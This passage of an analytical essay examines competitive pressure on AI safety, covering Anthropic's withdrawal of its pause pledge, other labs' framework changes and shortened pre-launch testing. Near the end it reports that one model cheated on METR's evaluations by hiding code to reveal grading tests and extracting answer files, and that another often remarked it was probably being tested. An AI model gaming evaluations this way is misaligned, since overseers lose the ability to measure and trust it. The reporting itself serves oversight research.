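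Their objections point to some remedies. Companies could test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and so rely less on public claims. They could also agree on how to measure a safeguard's strength. Britain's AI Security Institute has published methods for this, though it is unclear how widely companies use them. Neither step would stop the ratchet, because gradual decline can happen even when comparisons are accurate. Stopping it requires someone to track the total risk from all companies' models, and Williams and colleagues think both kinds of decline are more plausible without a regulator or similar body to do this.

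Other industries use comparisons to keep safety standards high. European transport regulators require new systems to be at least as safe as the best existing practice allows, so a company can't justify lower standards by pointing to a more dangerous competitor. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

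## Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

The competitor clauses of 2024 and 2025 were exceptions to promises that otherwise stayed in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the main promise. Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it no longer commits to stopping training or releases whenever its safeguards fall short. It may still pause, but in most circumstances it does not have to. Anthropic gave its rivals' likely behaviour as a reason for promising less.

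### What Anthropic had promised

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its 2023 policy and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

The policy also contained an escape clause, which Anthropic broadened in October 2024 to cover careless rivals in general. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review published by GovAI, that the clause was in a footnote and made all the policy's commitments conditional in principle. But both Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and its *Version 2.2* (2025) open by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

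Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the changes since 2023:

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets safety levels and promises a pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Broadens the escape clause, replaces fixed tests with a more general assessment, and allows six months between full assessments instead of three |
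| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds capability thresholds and drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the security standard for dangerous models |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the general pause commitment and adds Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Makes clear that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
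| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, request external reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated research and limits who sees the full Risk Reports |

Anthropic had been loosening parts of the policy for some time, usually citing what it had learned about testing. In 2024, for example, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and said that a three-month deadline led to rushed work. A change like that can be explained without competition.

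The change of May 2025 is harder to judge. Version 2.2 narrowed the level 3 security standard, which Anthropic was about to apply for the first time. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the possible thieves Anthropic had to guard against. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the level 3 standard.

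Anthropic argued that protection against insiders would add little. It was worried about biological attacks in which many people had access to an unguarded model, and it thought they would more probably get that access by bypassing the safeguards than by stealing the weights. It also argued that few employees were capable of such a theft. This argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests that the launch mattered too. If Anthropic's security could not stop sophisticated insiders, then under the earlier wording it would have had to delay the model or break its policy. Anthropic did not cite any rival's conduct among its reasons, so the episode is better evidence of pressure to release than of a response to a particular competitor.

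### Two sets of standards

In version 3, Anthropic separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4, both sets of standards are tied to four capability thresholds:

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its level 3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
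| AI replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply safeguards of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same kind of argument, covering well-funded groups, with security good enough to resist most theft by states |
| AI has enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
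| AI automates the work of large research teams | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, and test its models' behaviour | A strong argument that neither states, insiders nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

The two columns are almost the same for the first threshold and differ most for the last. Anthropic promises most where it already has working safeguards. For automated research, it promises to work hard on the problem but says it cannot by itself guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

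The difference is clearest in security. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels for model weights. Williams and Freund describe level 4 as protection against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic now recommends roughly this level to the industry for its two most demanding thresholds, but does not promise to reach it alone.

Anthropic also stopped listing the safeguards required for future safety levels. It now says a developer should make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. This allows for safeguards that nobody has invented yet, but it is harder to enforce because experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong, while an outsider can check whether a company has installed a specified control. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty and thinks an outside body, probably a regulator, should judge the arguments.

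### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and reviews

Version 3 adds requirements for Anthropic to publish its plans and assessments. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that the company describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals are not firm commitments, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals just because it has missed them.

The goals vary in difficulty. Anthropic completed one in April 2026 by starting two research projects on security. A harder goal, set in February, was to find as many ways around its biological and chemical safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal by its own assessment on 6 October, almost three months early, using an automated system.

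Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all of the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The report goes further than a system card because Anthropic must assess the total risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

The reports also contain a rule about comparisons with competitors. Suppose Anthropic concludes that AI like its own poses a high risk across the industry, but decides to continue partly because rivals' models pose that risk anyway. It must then publish:

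- what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards
- how the comparison affected its decision
- the benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This makes it much harder for the company to follow careless rivals quietly, though it can still follow them. Anthropic must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from everyone else's models. This requirement addresses one weakness of a moving baseline.

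Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand a review, which may be private. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and in a full review they publish their disagreements with the company. Some outside scrutiny began before the policy required it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026) reported that METR had questioned the methods of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

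### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix on competitors contains the remaining commitments to delay. Two situations require Anthropic to slow down, and both involve highly capable models.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
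- **All the relevant competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and will delay until it does.

Anthropic separately commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. It does not promise to delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund welcome the commitment as support for a race to the top. Companies rarely promise in writing to copy their rivals' better practices, but the cost condition excludes the expensive safeguards that competition is most likely to discourage.

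The commitments to delay do not cover the most familiar situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. They also do not apply when Anthropic is unsure which situation it is in, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell. If five competitors each had an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be only 59% (0.9⁵), which is far from strong evidence that they all are.

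This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. According to Williams and Freund, the earlier policy started with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless, while the new one starts with weaker future commitments that Anthropic strengthens if rivals are careful or far behind.

The definition of "highly capable" is therefore important, and Anthropic has made it more demanding. A model can meet it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defined that acceleration as progress at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI. Since July, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic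 observed before AI contributed much.

Suppose progress once reached 10 units a year and would now have fallen to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. Under version 3.1 this could count as a dramatic acceleration, because 10 is twice 5. Under version 3.4 progress would have to reach 20. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is not a sign of it. The definition is coherent, but it postpones when the company's remaining promises to delay would apply. Anthropic is not known to have announced that any model has crossed the threshold.

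### The case for the change

Anthropic's main argument in the policy was that total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

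Holden Karnofsky, who Williams and Freund say led the development of version 3, emphasizes faults in the earlier policy more. He thinks that policy worked well when its goals were difficult but achievable. The level 3 standard pushed many parts of the company to cooperate on making Claude harder to misuse, and he doubts that Anthropic would have built protections as strong without something like the policy.

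Higher levels, however, seemed to require protecting model weights from the best-funded states, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Employees could attempt projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away, but he thought neither was a useful plan.

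Karnofsky also believes the promise distorted judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have to stop, which would be extremely damaging to the company. Everyone assessing the model therefore had a reason to conclude that it was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he felt this pressure himself.

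A decision from the same month shows how much room there was for such pressure to affect Anthropic's judgment. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It added that this conclusion was becoming harder to support with confidence, because crossing the threshold was becoming difficult to rule out, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks after the announcement, version 3 of the policy removed that threshold.

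Karnofsky's point about incentives is convincing, but version 3 does not fully solve the problem. Declaring a model highly capable can still bring a delay or a compulsory review, so Anthropic has a reason to put off the declaration. Any rule with unwelcome consequences creates this temptation. A company can reduce it by removing the consequences, as Anthropic mostly did, or by giving the decision to someone the consequences would not affect.

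### Objections and replies

Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public criticism and perhaps government action, but Anthropic would attract less attention by admitting the danger in a report and defending the release. They also think a pause could have been a credible warning to the world, since a company would be unlikely to give up so much revenue over a danger it didn't believe in.

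Karnofsky answers that there may be a long period in which a company can neither show that a model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards, and despite considerable research, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He expects that a company that paused at such a point would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He accepts that a lone pause might be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define them in advance. His argument is a good reason not to make a pause automatic at the first sign of danger, but a weaker reason to have no automatic pause at all, because a company could require stronger evidence before pausing.

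Mowshowitz's main complaint, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between keeping the promise and going ahead with a model. Karnofsky replies that the policy was always open to revision and had always allowed for careless competitors, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

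That admission is important because the impression came from Anthropic's own words. The company had drawn attention to the pause commitment and called the policy unilateral, but put the broad escape clause in a footnote. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 because of the promise would have had good reason to take it literally. Dropping the promise also weakens the part of the race to the top that works through recruitment, because people who join a company for a practice it later withdraws have less reason to trust its next promise.

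In a second essay on the policy, Mowshowitz calls version 3 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the plan at any time, so he thinks its value depends on how much one trusts the company. Williams and Freund have a similar concern about the new reports, because Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove. They think it could have promised a minimum level of spending on its safety goals, or required board approval for releases above a certain capability, neither of which would have depended on what rivals did.

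Karnofsky thinks detailed rules matter less than the quality of what companies publish. He acknowledges that nothing in the policy forces a Risk Report to be good, but outsiders can compare companies' reports, and this may push rivals to match the best. The spread of safety frameworks gives some reason to doubt that they will, since the most demanding parts were adopted least widely.

Finally, Williams and Freund argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, later listed version 3 among several actions that made him question what Anthropic stood for. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answered by listing costly decisions, including support for California's AI law and for export controls, and strict filters against biological misuse. These decisions are relevant to the company's general good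 faith, but they don't answer the narrower complaint that a company that depends on regulation to make its safety standards affordable should treat that regulation as urgent.

On balance, Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise it would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in use.

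### How much competition explains

Anthropic's own explanation comes close to the definition of a race to the bottom. The company weakened a promise because it expected rivals not to match it, and it still recommends the stronger standard if everyone adopts it. But the promise was about future models. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic had never reached the point at which the 2023 policy would have forced it to stop, so the change did not shorten a pause.

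Karnofsky's account complicates this, because he presents the rewrite mainly as a way to correct a bad design. He would probably have wanted more flexible goals even without competitors. But competition made several of the faults he describes much more serious. A years-long pause would be less damaging if rivals paused too, and employees would then have less reason to avoid declaring a model dangerous. Karnofsky says slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same, but he does not think that is plausible.

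Anthropic also cited the lack of regulation. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes the company's complaint that governments had come to put competitiveness and economic growth first. This fits with the explanation from rivalry, since a rule enforced on every company would have removed much of the disadvantage of pausing. But it does little to explain why Anthropic dropped the promise when it did, because Karnofsky says he had known for some time that sufficient regulation was unlikely.

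The difficulty of the security standard explains more. He argues that companies cannot currently reach RAND's highest security level, and a company without rivals would face the same technical problem. But it could take longer to solve the problem and would lose less while it waited, so competition made a promise that was already hard to keep even harder.

The dispute with the Pentagon is the weakest of these explanations. In the same week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end Anthropic's contracts or declare the company a supply chain risk unless it accepted new terms for military use of Claude, and City AM reported the two stories together. But the dispute was about uses such as autonomous weapons and surveillance, which the Responsible Scaling Policy did not cover. Karnofsky had also begun pressing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year earlier. The dispute may have affected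 the atmosphere in which Anthropic announced the change, but there is no good evidence that it caused the change.

The newspaper also wrote that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one, but this is too narrow. Anthropic is free to continue even if nobody has released such a model, unless it is clearly ahead or all the relevant competitors are careful. AI Now Institute's headline, which said that Anthropic had loosened its pledge so that it could compete with its peers, is more accurate, though it leaves out the company's claim that it needs to keep up to do safety research. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish that motive from the wish to sell more, because both lead to the same decision.

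In November 2026, after Anthropic had dropped the promise, Amodei still postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks to make safety and security improvements. Scripps News described the delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger.

### Whether others retreated too

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026 appears to support their concern. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges to pause.

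The companies' texts support the finding to different degrees:

| Company | Relevant change | Could it be a response to version 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaced a general pause commitment with narrow conditions in February 2026 | It is the change itself |
| OpenAI | Added its competitor clause in April 2025, while still promising not to deploy highly capable models without sufficient safeguards | No, it came ten months earlier |
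| Google DeepMind | Made its protocols partly dependent on rivals in February 2025, then removed the most explicit statement of this in September | No, both changes came earlier |
| Meta | Issued a new framework in April 2026; the first had already defined critical risk very narrowly | Possibly, judging by the date |

Only Anthropic clearly withdrew a general promise to stop. In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting both development and deployment in all four companies' frameworks. OpenAI had made it easier to lower the safeguards a pause would depend on, but this weakened its commitments less than Anthropic's change did. Google DeepMind strengthened some parts of its framework and weakened others. Meta had less of a pledge to withdraw because its first framework already left it so much room to continue.

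OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their safeguards partly dependent on rivals about a year before version 3, which is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic simply gave way first and the others followed. Meta is the only one of the other three companies whose known change came after version 3, and the timing alone does not show that it copied Anthropic.

The institute also advocates pauses, and in March 2023 it organised an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It is therefore naturally inclined to give great weight to the loss of pause pledges. Anyone can compare the published documents, so this is no reason to dismiss its finding about them, but it is a reason to be careful with a single description for four rather different changes. The reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the highest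 grade, so they did not treat the retreat as decisive.

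## Launch dates and time spent on safety testing

Companies seldom disclose how many days their testers had before a launch. It is easier to check whether a company published the system card on time, but that does not reliably show whether the testing was careful or hurried.

The table lists what is known about twelve launches. A dash means that the testing time is not well established.

| Model | Release | Testing time | System card | Rival launch nearby |
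|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | About seven months after training | Same day | Claude, same day |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | About a week for the final risk tests; outsiders had unfinished versions from early March | 87 days later | Google's developer conference, next day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | — | 22 days later | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a month earlier |
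| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | — | None | Gemini 2.5 Flash, three days later |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Same day | Gemini 2.5 Flash, next day |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | — | Six weeks later | Kimi K2, within three days |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | — | Same day | Gemini 3 Pro, 23 days earlier |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | Under two weeks for one outside tester | Same day | GPT-5.3-Codex, same day |
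| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | — | Same day | Claude Opus 4.6, same day |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade (Google) | 12 February 2026 | — | None of its own | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a week earlier |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | — | With the launch | Claude Fable 5.1, two days earlier |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | — | Same day | Claude Fable 5.2, which OpenAI used for comparison |

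### The first chatbots

Anthropic kept its first chatbot for research in 2022 instead of releasing it. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had heard about the chatbot while still preparing GPT-4, and that its leaders told staff to launch OpenAI's own chatbot within weeks. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, using an older model. If the report is right, OpenAI was reacting to a launch that Anthropic had decided against. Holding back a product does little to slow a race when rivals know about it and expect its release.

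GPT-4 had much more time for safety testing. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and says it then spent more than six months making it safer. Some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's account of a later Financial Times report, so a test lasting a week or two would probably have missed them. However, the release was less cautious than the seven months between the end of training and OpenAI's own launch suggest, because Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, five weeks before that launch.

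Bing's chatbot produced threats and declarations of love in long conversations. Within days Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. A few more weeks of testing with ordinary users might have revealed the problem before the launch.

Google had kept a similar chatbot, LaMDA, out of general use, partly because it feared that errors would damage its reputation. It announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google employees had found Bard's advice dangerous and that a senior manager had overruled her team's judgement that Bard was not ready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. Google's launch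 is among the clearest cases of a race to the bottom, because the company gave up a cautious practice soon after a rival's success and Microsoft openly claimed credit.

### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI's leaders set the launch date for GPT-4o before its safety staff had finished testing the model. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that employees had squeezed the final risk tests into about a week, and Windows Central reports that the company had planned the launch party before the tests took place. In September the Wall Street Journal put the time at nine days and reported that the schedule was short because executives wanted to present the model before Google's annual developer conference, which opened the day after the launch.

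OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Its system card, published in August, partly supports the claim about safety. Outside testers had worked on successive versions of the model since early March, so the single week covered only the last stage of testing. But those final tests were the ones OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework required, and they were supposed to inform the decision to release.

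The Journal also reported that a later analysis put the model above OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. OpenAI's system card rated persuasion as medium, a level at which its rules allowed release, so it is unclear whether the rush led to a wrong decision. The evidence of the rush comes mainly from unnamed employees, but it is strong because two newspapers reported it independently and OpenAI disputed the effect on safety more than the timetable.

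### From months to days

The Financial Times claimed on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, and quotes one as saying that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less".

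The sources also said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. This is direct testimony that competition shortened the tests, although it concerns pressure from rivals in general, not a response to a particular rival's launch date.

Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to its automated tests. Automation can save time without losing quality. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, while a panel of experts might need weeks. Four days after the report, OpenAI announced its revised Preparedness Framework and described automated evaluations as a way to keep up with a faster pace of releases. Automation therefore doesn't rule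 out competition as an explanation, since OpenAI was automating tests partly to launch more often.

Another possible explanation is that testers began earlier. OpenAI gave some of them checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete. Someone who has a checkpoint for five weeks and the finished model for three days could truthfully report either three days of testing or more than a month. The Decoder reports that a former technical employee called relying on checkpoints bad practice, because the company might release a model that nobody had tested in its final form. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. That may usually be true, but a late change could still weaken a safeguard or add an ability.

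The report's most specific criticism is that OpenAI appeared to have dropped a test it had committed to running. The test involves fine-tuning a model, which means giving it extra training on a dangerous subject, to see how much a determined attacker could get out of it. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model from January 2025, mentioned that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve one biological task but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. Faster automated tests do not explain the omission, because fine-tuning was slow, expensive work that OpenAI had said it would do.

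METR, an outside tester, wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple software around the model, and that the results might therefore understate what o3 could do.

### Late and missing system cards

Four launches between March 2025 and February 2026 drew complaints about missing safety reports. In three cases, the company argued that that type of release did not need a report.

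Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card 22 days later. Google said that the first version was experimental, though the public could already use it, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of over 50 standard tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its dates imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on its release day, so by this measure the most capable model in the world had no published safety report for three weeks.

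OpenAI had a better argument for releasing GPT-4.1 without a separate system card. It said the model was not a frontier model, and GPT-4.1 did score lower on Epoch AI's index (137.5) than o3-mini (141.4), which OpenAI had released more than two months earlier. OpenAI published a card for o3, its stronger model, two days after GPT-4.1 came out, so the lack of a card for GPT-4.1 can be explained without assuming a rushed schedule.

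xAI could not say the same of Grok 4, which equalled o3's score of 147.1. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but xAI did not publish any results at the launch. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly within a week. xAI then published a model card on 20 August, about six weeks after the release and in the same month as its final safety framework. The order of events fits a race to the top through reputation, in which rivals' staff embarrass a company into adopting a common practice. But the framework was already six months overdue, and xAI may have planned to publish both documents together.

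Google's next dispute was about what counted as a new model. On 12 February 2026 it upgraded Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The upgraded version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. Gallagher's group, the watchdog Midas Project, asked whether Google had published any. Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied, then added that it had done further safety tests before the launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. That is plausible given the jump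 in performance, but Google has not confirmed it.

No one has produced evidence that a rival's launch date caused any of these four lapses. Publishing a model card late may save a company little testing time, because it can run the tests and write them up afterwards. But the delay removes the chance for outsiders to object before people start using the model.

Publishing safety test results on time does not guarantee that they will affect the release. xAI's final framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. OpenAI faced a complaint that it had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required.

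### How often the lead changes

By 2026, almost any launch date a company chose was close to another company's. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that GPT-4 had led the capabilities index for roughly a year, far longer than any later model. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Half of those models held first place for about seven weeks or less.

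Epoch AI counts changes in the leading model, and OpenAI often overtook itself. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which could give the impression that companies kept overtaking each other. OpenAI's next model ended three of the five longest leads after GPT-4's, those of o1-mini, o3-pro and GPT-5. Judging by the listed scores, Google was the only company besides OpenAI to hold the lead for more than a day from August 2025 to June 2026. Its Gemini 3 Pro led from 18 November 2025 until GPT-5.2 overtook it on 11 December.

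The index also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 155.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The seven-week figure is a good measure of how quickly new models arrive, but it doesn't reliably show how often customers have a strong reason to switch companies.

GPT-5.2 is the best recent example of a launch that responded to a rival. Two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. The Verge reported that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-5.2, which it had planned for later in December, because of Google. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said that the code red had helped but was not the reason for releasing the model that week, and that OpenAI had been working on it for many months. There is no public evidence that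 OpenAI cut a safety test to meet the earlier date.

TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to announce their models at the same time on 5 February 2026, but that Anthropic moved its announcement 15 minutes earlier. The change shows that they competed for attention that day, but it was too small to affect safety testing. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra launched within three days of each other in September, and no participant has publicly said that either date affected the other.

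Some launches will fall close together by chance. By a rough count of Epoch AI's list, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI released nine notable models in the 125 days from 5 February to 9 June 2026. If those dates had been random, an OpenAI launch would have had about a 40% chance (1 − e^(−7 × 9/125)) of falling within three days of one of them, before or after, and about a 7% chance of falling on the same day. Two launches close together are therefore weak evidence of a race unless someone inside a company explains the timing.

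Frequent launches also make GPT-4 a doubtful standard for later models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at intervals of 56, 28 and 49 days. To hold GPT-5.5 for six months before its release, OpenAI would have had to finish it before GPT-5.1 came out, then release four other versions while it waited. Each of these updates scored only 0.4 to 2.4 points higher in the index than the previous model, and a small update does not need every test that a new model needs.

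A small update can still cross an important threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra's name suggests a minor revision of GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI reported that it was the first model it had released externally to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement in its framework. A company that shortened testing for small updates could therefore give its shortest tests to models that cross such a threshold.

### What testers could learn in the time

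OpenAI's relations with outside testers seem to have improved since the complaints of 2025. In a post on external testing, OpenAI says it has given testers early checkpoints, some of its own results and versions of models with fewer safeguards. In June 2026, METR also had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). The earlier objection that outsiders tested only unfinished versions therefore doesn't apply to this evaluation. OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve METR's public summary, because METR had received sensitive information.

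Even with this access, METR could not get a dependable result from its main test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate answers to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating. More days would have allowed more checking, but the tests needed redesigning.

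Britain's AI Security Institute found that a new test can become too easy for AI models in less time than it takes to build. The institute spent five months creating a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra had also solved the test in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute said the results are a lower bound on what the models can do.

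These figures partly support OpenAI's defence of short testing periods, since running a very hard test now takes hours. They also show why the number of days before a launch is an incomplete measure. Most of the work is inventing tests that a new model cannot easily pass, which testers have to do before they see the model. Pressure for frequent launches can harm this work even if every model gets the same number of days, because each new version may make the previous tests useless. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities of models already on the market were similarly becoming harder to measure.

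Another problem with testing a model's behaviour is that the model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the release. Anthropic reported in the system card that Apollo found no serious misconduct in its first tests of the model, but that its output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much. More time would have been useful, but there is no public evidence about whether GPT-5.3-Codex, due for release the same day, made Anthropic less willing to wait.

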